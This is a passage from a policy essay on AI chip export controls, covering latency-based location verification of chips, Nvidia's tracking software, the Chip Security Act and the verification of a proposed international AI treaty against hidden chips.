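Splitting an order also gives inspectors more chances to find it. If BIS visited a random 5 per cent of small buyers and could recognise a fake one, it would have a 99.8 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the 125 shell companies (1 − 0.95^125). The servers might be gone by then, but the discovery could lead investigators to the other companies and stop the next set of orders.

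### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on knowing who the buyer is. The main proposal uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. Advanced chips already hold the secret key that this requires, so the method needs new software more than new hardware. It works like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
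2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The server works out how far away the chip could be.

The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The last step relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so:

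maximum distance in km = 150 × delay in milliseconds

If a landmark in Singapore gets a correct reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km. It could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but not in mainland China, all of which is farther away.

Most sources of error slow the reply, including indirect cable routes, network congestion and the time the chip needs to sign. Extra delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. A poor connection may therefore cause an honest owner to fail the test, but it can't help a smuggler pass.

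Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless warn that someone with an unusually fast connection could reduce the delay and make a chip appear to be elsewhere. This could work if the system estimates distance from typical internet speeds, which are well below the speed of light. It doesn't affect the calculation above, which assumes the fastest possible signal, but that assumption makes the result less precise.

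Landmarks also have to be close to the chips. Light in an optical cable travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal from a landmark in Singapore to a chip in Bangkok, more than 1,400 km away, would take at least 14 milliseconds to go there and back. A data centre in Bangkok would therefore fail the 10-millisecond test even if its operator were honest, and would need a landmark in Thailand. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so even a landmark in the city would have to receive the reply in under a millisecond to rule out a chip in China. That may be less time than the chip takes to sign the reply.

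Such a system would be cheap to run. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. The annual cost equals the price of 5 to 23 B300 servers, which sell for about $550,000 each in the United States.

### What the delay test misses

The test assumes that nobody can copy the chip's key. If someone could, another machine near the landmark could respond in place of a chip in China. The test also assumes that the landmarks are secure and honestly run, since anyone who controlled one could report false times. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a dense network of landmarks near high-risk countries and a register that ties each chip to a declared site. Using several landmarks would make it harder for an attacker to mislead BIS by compromising one server.

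The chip must also be switched on and connected to a network, so the test doesn't work while chips are in a shipping container or a warehouse. Some legitimate data centres keep their machines off the internet for security.

A smuggled chip will usually send no reply to the location test, rather than one that reveals where it is. The test lets an honest owner prove that its chips are where they should be, but BIS or the supplier still has to decide what to do about chips that don't reply. Without a register, they may not know which chips those are.

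A deadline for each chip's first reply would help, because without one Company-1 could have explained a few months of silence by saying that its data centre wasn't ready. If each chip had to reply within, say, 90 days of delivery, thousands of missing replies would have signalled a problem before any auditor visited the site. BIS would also have had good reason to reject the excuse and ask the company to switch on some of the servers.

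Frequent tests would also catch a buyer that installs its chips for one inspection and then moves them. A daily test would have been much more useful than a single visit in the case of the Malaysian broker that Grunewald and Fist describe.

Location verification can't reveal a remote user, because rented chips stay where they should be. It therefore addresses a different problem from restricting sales to approved buyers, and a system that used only one of these measures would leave an obvious way around the controls.

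### Nvidia's location software

Engineers have built a version of the delay test for the H100 that Avellar and Grunewald call "rudimentary". *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) also cites a demonstration on H100s as a reason to adopt the method. A demonstration shows that the chips can answer the challenge, but not how often an honest data centre with an ordinary connection would fail the test, or how well the system would resist a determined smuggler.

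Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 to let customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia told Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but the company would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The company planned to introduce the location feature first on its Blackwell chips, which are newer than most of the hardware in the American reseller cases.

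EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software combines communication delay with telemetry, the data that servers send about how they are running. The delay is stronger evidence when an operator is dishonest, because Nvidia can measure it from its own servers. Telemetry comes from the operator's machines, so its value depends on how well the software protects it from tampering.

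When Nvidia made the free tool compulsory for foreign companies that rent out its chips, it said BIS would be able to use the results in audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). This matters because Nvidia would otherwise be checking its own customers and deciding alone what to do about any that failed. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date, and cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, that the tool's location reading is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

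A location accurate to within 20 miles is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, though not always from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait. That would usually be accurate enough for keeping chips out of China, but an inspector would still need an address to find the building they were in.

Nvidia can also offer partner status as an incentive to accept monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. This is a private version of the approved-buyer scheme, and Nvidia could introduce it faster than BIS could write a rule. But Nvidia can relax it whenever it wants, and a company that doesn't care about partner status may still be able to buy from a reseller.

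### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would turn some of these proposals into law. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced it in May 2025. Its central requirement has since become looser.

An August 2025 version of the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have required a mechanism that "permits location verification" before a covered chip could leave the country. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 would require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman notes that the Commerce Department could choose one of about four kinds of mechanism, including delay-based verification.

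Another possibility is to let companies vouch for their own chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted periodic certifications from American-headquartered companies that all their chips were accounted for, as long as they kept secure control of the hardware. That is reasonable for Microsoft, which runs its own data centres and has a lot to lose by lying, but it would be a mistake to accept the same promise from a small reseller.

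The choice of mechanism matters because dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case might pass a scheduled inventory but could not answer a cryptographic challenge.

The March text also applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A smuggler who labels accelerators as "adapters" won't add a security mechanism before shipping them. The law would affect that kind of smuggling only if manufacturers built the mechanism into every chip, including those for American customers.

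The bill has moved through Congress faster in 2026. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment begins by ordering Commerce to assess possible mechanisms and develop incentives for the industry to adopt them. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that Senate leaders also planned to include it in their version. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) described Tim Scott's approval on 3 December as the first sign that he supported the act and the two other chip bills.

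Faisal reported the next day that congressional leaders could release the defence package within days. The Chip Security Act was not yet law, and the final wording was not public. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act looked likely to pass. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline, Commerce will have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

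### Security, privacy and foreign trust

Chip companies have questioned whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the remark, Newsroom America reports.

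Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it hard to argue that rough location checks are infeasible. The objection that they are untested is stronger. A trial at a few hundred data centres, with some chips deliberately moved to see whether the system detects the move, would help answer that objection.

Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips, including systems in allied countries. Any feature that responds to external messages adds code that may contain a mistake, and that mistake could affect millions of chips.

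The risk depends on the design. An attacker can do much less with a chip that only signs a random number than with one that accepts commands to slow down or switch off. The owner could also route the messages through its own gateway, so that the chip never connected directly to the internet. The gateway would add a little delay but could not make the chip look closer than it is. Publishing the code for outside experts to examine would also reduce the risk.

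The delay test also needs little private information. It can show that a chip is within a certain distance of Singapore without revealing what the chip is computing. Telemetry is more sensitive, because data on how hard the chips are working could reveal something about a customer's business to Nvidia or the US government. Foreign buyers would find it easier to accept a law requiring only the signed reply than one requiring Nvidia's full monitoring software.

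Those buyers may still object. The Semiconductor Industry Association has warned that rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven" features could undermine trust in American chips worldwide. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* quotes this warning and names GeoComply among the bill's corporate supporters. Both sides have a commercial interest, since chipmakers want to keep selling abroad and GeoComply sells location checks.

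A data centre operator in Malaysia that wants more Nvidia chips will probably accept a location test if it avoids a long wait for a licence, but has less reason to accept one if it still needs the licence. BIS could make the test more attractive by processing applications faster for buyers whose chips respond to it regularly. Buyers in countries with poor relations with Washington may be harder to persuade, particularly if Chinese suppliers advertise chips that don't report their location.

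Beijing has already objected. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later, when the Senate moved to add the three chip bills to the defence bill, Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

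A tracking requirement would give China another reason to refuse licensed H200s, but the immediate commercial loss would be small because that trade had already stopped. The politics are unlikely to deter black-market buyers, since they already pay several times the American price. They would, however, have to prevent their chips from responding to Nvidia's servers and forgo any updates or services that required a response.

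## Whether AI can still be governed through chips

Export controls are one use of a broader idea, that governments can shape the development of AI by controlling the computing power it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out this idea at length. AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power. The first two are easy to copy, which makes them hard to restrict. For example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and two people can't use the same capacity at the same time.

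Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes computing power unusually easy to govern. Large amounts of it are detectable, owners can deny others access to it, officials can count it, and very few companies supply it. A government could therefore see who can build powerful AI, direct chips towards uses it prefers and cut off developers who break the rules. It could also leave nearly all other computing alone, because AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022.

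### The four premises after a resale

Large data centres are hard to hide. They can cover several football fields, and only about 140 in the world drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023, according to an estimate that Sastry and colleagues cite. Resellers handle far fewer chips than these data centres hold. If a server with eight H100s draws 10 kilowatts, 1,000 H100s need about 1.25 megawatts, excluding cooling. About 500 data centres had a capacity above 10 megawatts, and many of them could hold 1,000 H100s among their ordinary servers. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves, from production through resale, instead of searching for data centres.

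A cloud company can cut off a customer because it keeps the chips, but a supplier loses that power once it sells them. If a reseller sends a server to Shenzhen, the new owner decides who may use it. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes returning some control to the supplier through firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip. The chip would stop working unless it periodically received a new cryptographic authorisation. This could make a newly smuggled chip much less valuable, but someone who already has a diverted chip is unlikely to install the new firmware.

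Counting chips works best at the factory. Sastry and colleagues think it would be very hard to build a secret factory for advanced chips, so a government with the manufacturers' records would know roughly how many of these chips exist. But, as *5G CATS* points out, export controls govern sales and don't verify where the chips end up. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry in which manufacturers, sellers and resellers report every transfer, similar to the reporting duty Grunewald and Fist drafted, but worldwide.

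Supply is most concentrated in manufacturing. TSMC made about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips that contract factories produced in 2020, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips then spread out among distributors and resellers, but most AI computing capacity ends up in relatively few large data centres, as *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) notes. Resale therefore weakens the case for governing AI through chips mainly for computing outside those data centres. Whether that computing matters depends on a government's aims.

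### Three standards of success

A government might want to keep every restricted chip out of China, to make them expensive and slow to get, or to know where most of the world's chips are. People who disagree about whether the controls work are often judging them by different goals.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025. If the aim was to keep every chip out, the controls failed badly by that estimate.

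On the same estimate, the export controls look more effective if their aim was to limit China's total computing power. Epoch AI puts the smuggled chips at about a third of China's stock and 3 per cent of the world's, which implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents out of 22 million. Smuggling would then have raised China's share of the world's stock from about 6 per cent to 9 per cent. That is a large gain, but the rest of the world still had about ten times as much computing power as China.

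Price and delay are better measures of how hard chips are to get. By that standard, the controls did poorly in 2024, when smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones and arrived within weeks. They did much better in late 2026, when sellers in Shenzhen were asking five to six times the American price. China can have a large stock of chips smuggled in earlier years and still find it hard to get more.

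Knowing where the chips are is a separate problem. If smugglers took 3 per cent of the world's chips, the other 97 per cent could all be legal and governments still might not know which buildings they are in.

### The dispute over the controls

Despite the smuggling, Grunewald and Bruna Avellar call the controls indispensable. They judge a method of checking on chips by whether it makes evasion more expensive, even if some smugglers get through. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, similarly says that the controls have slowed China, which has far fewer H100s than it wants but can still get useful numbers from cloud companies and marketplaces.

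Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying they had given Chinese chipmakers the energy and government support to develop faster. Nvidia would gain a great deal from selling freely in China, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) offers some evidence for Huang's view. It cites a study that found no sign of the controls hindering innovation at thirty semiconductor companies. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. But these mostly measure effort, and a company that loses its foreign supplier has to do more research even if it ends up with a worse chip.

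*Mutually Assured Deregulation* also cites DeepSeek, which trained a strong model on H800s. But Nvidia could sell the H800 in China without a licence until late October 2023. DeepSeek's success shows what engineers could do with a chip the original controls allowed, but it is little evidence of how they would have managed without it.

Huang's argument is stronger over the long term. Sastry and colleagues, who support governing AI through chips, also warn that denying China chips gives it a reason to build a supply chain without American companies. Such a supply chain would reduce American influence over Chinese AI. But Beijing held back approval for large imports of licensed H200s in 2026, when Washington was willing to allow them. This suggests that China would keep trying to replace Nvidia even if the controls ended.

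Grunewald and Huang could both be right, because the controls could leave Chinese laboratories short of chips this year and give them a better domestic supplier in 2030.

Another view is that controls on chipmaking equipment should come first. Resellers can move a server in a box, but a lithography machine is enormous and needs specialists from its manufacturer to install and maintain it. ASML sells only a few dozen of its most advanced machines a year, so officials could track each one. Barnett wants governments to allow such equipment only in countries likely to accept inspections later, since tracking new chips is much easier when few factories can make them.

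Equipment controls would also address part of Huang's objection, because they make it harder for Chinese companies to replace the chips they can't buy. But they don't affect servers already on sale in Kuala Lumpur, and a permitted factory can still be deceived about its customer, as TSMC apparently was about Huawei. Chip controls take effect faster than equipment controls but are harder to enforce, so the two work better together than either does alone.

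### What the gap between models can show

Chinese models are a few months behind American ones. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. In October, Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States paused. These figures measure different things, so they don't show whether the gap has narrowed.

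Critics of the controls can argue that a three-month lead is too small to justify them, and supporters can reply that China would have caught up without them. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how good Chinese models would be if the controls had never existed.

Chips are only one influence on the gap. Chinese companies have many excellent engineers, learn from published research and can train their models on the answers of American models. They have also rented chips abroad, often legally. All of this could keep the gap small even if the controls made chips scarce. The comparison also leaves out models that American companies use internally but haven't released.

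Test scores also don't measure everything chips are used for. A laboratory with few chips may produce a model nearly as good as the best American one but be unable to serve as many customers or run as many experiments for the next model. Comparing Chinese companies that have plenty of chips with those that don't would reveal more about the effect of the controls than comparing the best Chinese and American models.

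### Licensing and tracking every high-end chip

Some proposals require chip controls to do much more than delay China. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments should treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Their licensing system could exempt companies with a good record if they reported every resale or relocation of chips. Tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips in data centres. Officials would verify that chips declared broken or obsolete were disposed of, so that nobody could quietly resell them.

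Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang intend this part of the plan mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. To restrain China, they rely more on the threat that rival powers would sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. An untracked server would therefore matter more to their plan in the hands of a terrorist group than at a Chinese internet company.

The number of untracked chips the plan could tolerate depends on what such a group wants to do with them. Barnett says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so a group that bought a few hundred from corrupt resellers would fall far short. But a few chips can run the finished model. If the group had already stolen or downloaded a dangerous model, one server might be enough to run it, and no licensing system is likely to stop every sale of a single server.

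Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that their measures would be imperfect and also want stronger protection for model weights. That protection has to be the main defense against small groups. Tracking chips is more useful for preventing a hostile state from gathering enough of them to train its own powerful model.

### Verifying an international agreement

A treaty to limit AI development would be harder to protect from untracked chips. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted one for a coalition led by the United States and China. They want to prevent the development of AI much more capable than humans until it is safe. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

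The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be kept at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The time that a hidden group of chips would need to reach one of these limits is:

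time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved)

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If training achieves 40 per cent of that speed and the chips are properly connected, the times are:

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months |
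| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |

A hidden group of 1,000 chips could therefore break the treaty's main limit in a month. The 2,400 H100s and H200s that Hao Global ordered could have done so in 12 days. A single undetected order of that size could defeat the treaty, while export controls could miss many and still slow China's AI industry.

Barnett argues that the number of untracked chips therefore matters, as well as their share of the total. If inspectors had located 99 per cent of the 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, about 220,000 would still be missing, enough for 220 groups of 1,000. Scattered chips are less dangerous than chips in one building, because training across many sites is harder. Better methods for training across sites would make scattered chips more dangerous.

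*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for larger projects, which use thousands of chips for several months. Under an agreement on that scale, inspectors could ignore a few hundred missing chips, but they would still have to rule out hidden data centres and large, scattered collections of chips, and check how the known data centres were being used.

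Baker and colleagues describe six ways of checking, each of which could provide separate evidence:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do;
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips;
- sensors that measure physical signs of use, such as power consumption;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

Governments could start using the last three fairly soon, though it is unclear how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. The technical methods need more research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the methods a treaty needs most are also the least developed. It cites an estimate that building meters into chips to count their operations would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If work began now, enough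 chips would have meters some time between 2032 and the end of 2034.

Ansari argues that the hardware should reliably reveal tampering but doesn't have to make it impossible. International nuclear inspectors use the same standard. That goal is more realistic, but it only helps with chips that inspectors can find.

### What to do about chips already sold

As a diverted chip ages, it matters less for export controls but more for a treaty. Export controls aim to preserve a lead, and an old A100 does less to help a Chinese laboratory keep up as its competitors buy newer chips. A treaty aims to prevent anyone from building a model above some level of danger, and better algorithms let developers get closer to that level each year with the same A100.

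Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a job that needs 1,000 chips for a month today would need about 110 in two years. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms partly for this reason, but governments may find researchers harder to monitor than chips.

To find existing chips, Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare any group above the limit. Governments would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers, server builders and distributors. They could also pay owners to move their chips to monitored sites, and buy broken chips so that nobody repaired them. If one country suspected another of hiding chips, it could ask for an inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. The draft allows at most 20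 such inspections a year in each country, so inspectors would need good intelligence about where to look.

Sales records are least useful for smuggled chips, because the last accurate entry may name a company in Singapore that no longer exists. China's participation would help a great deal in finding them. Epoch AI notes that selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so the owners have mainly been hiding them from the US government. The Chinese government could offer to buy the chips or promise not to identify their owners to American officials.

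American officials would then have to decide whether to believe the result. If China declared 500,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the count could be complete or could leave out more than a million, since Epoch AI's range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Officials would have no reliable total to check it against, and the draft treaty's main limit could fail if China had kept back only 1,000.

New chips would be much easier to track, because governments could register each one at the factory and require it to show its location from the day its owner switched it on. If the world's stock doubled every year, the 660,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate would fall from 3 per cent of the total to less than 1 per cent in two years, but nearly all of them would still work. Barnett warns that nobody knows how many untracked chips would make a treaty unworkable, so he wants governments to start tracking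 chips before they decide whether they need a treaty.
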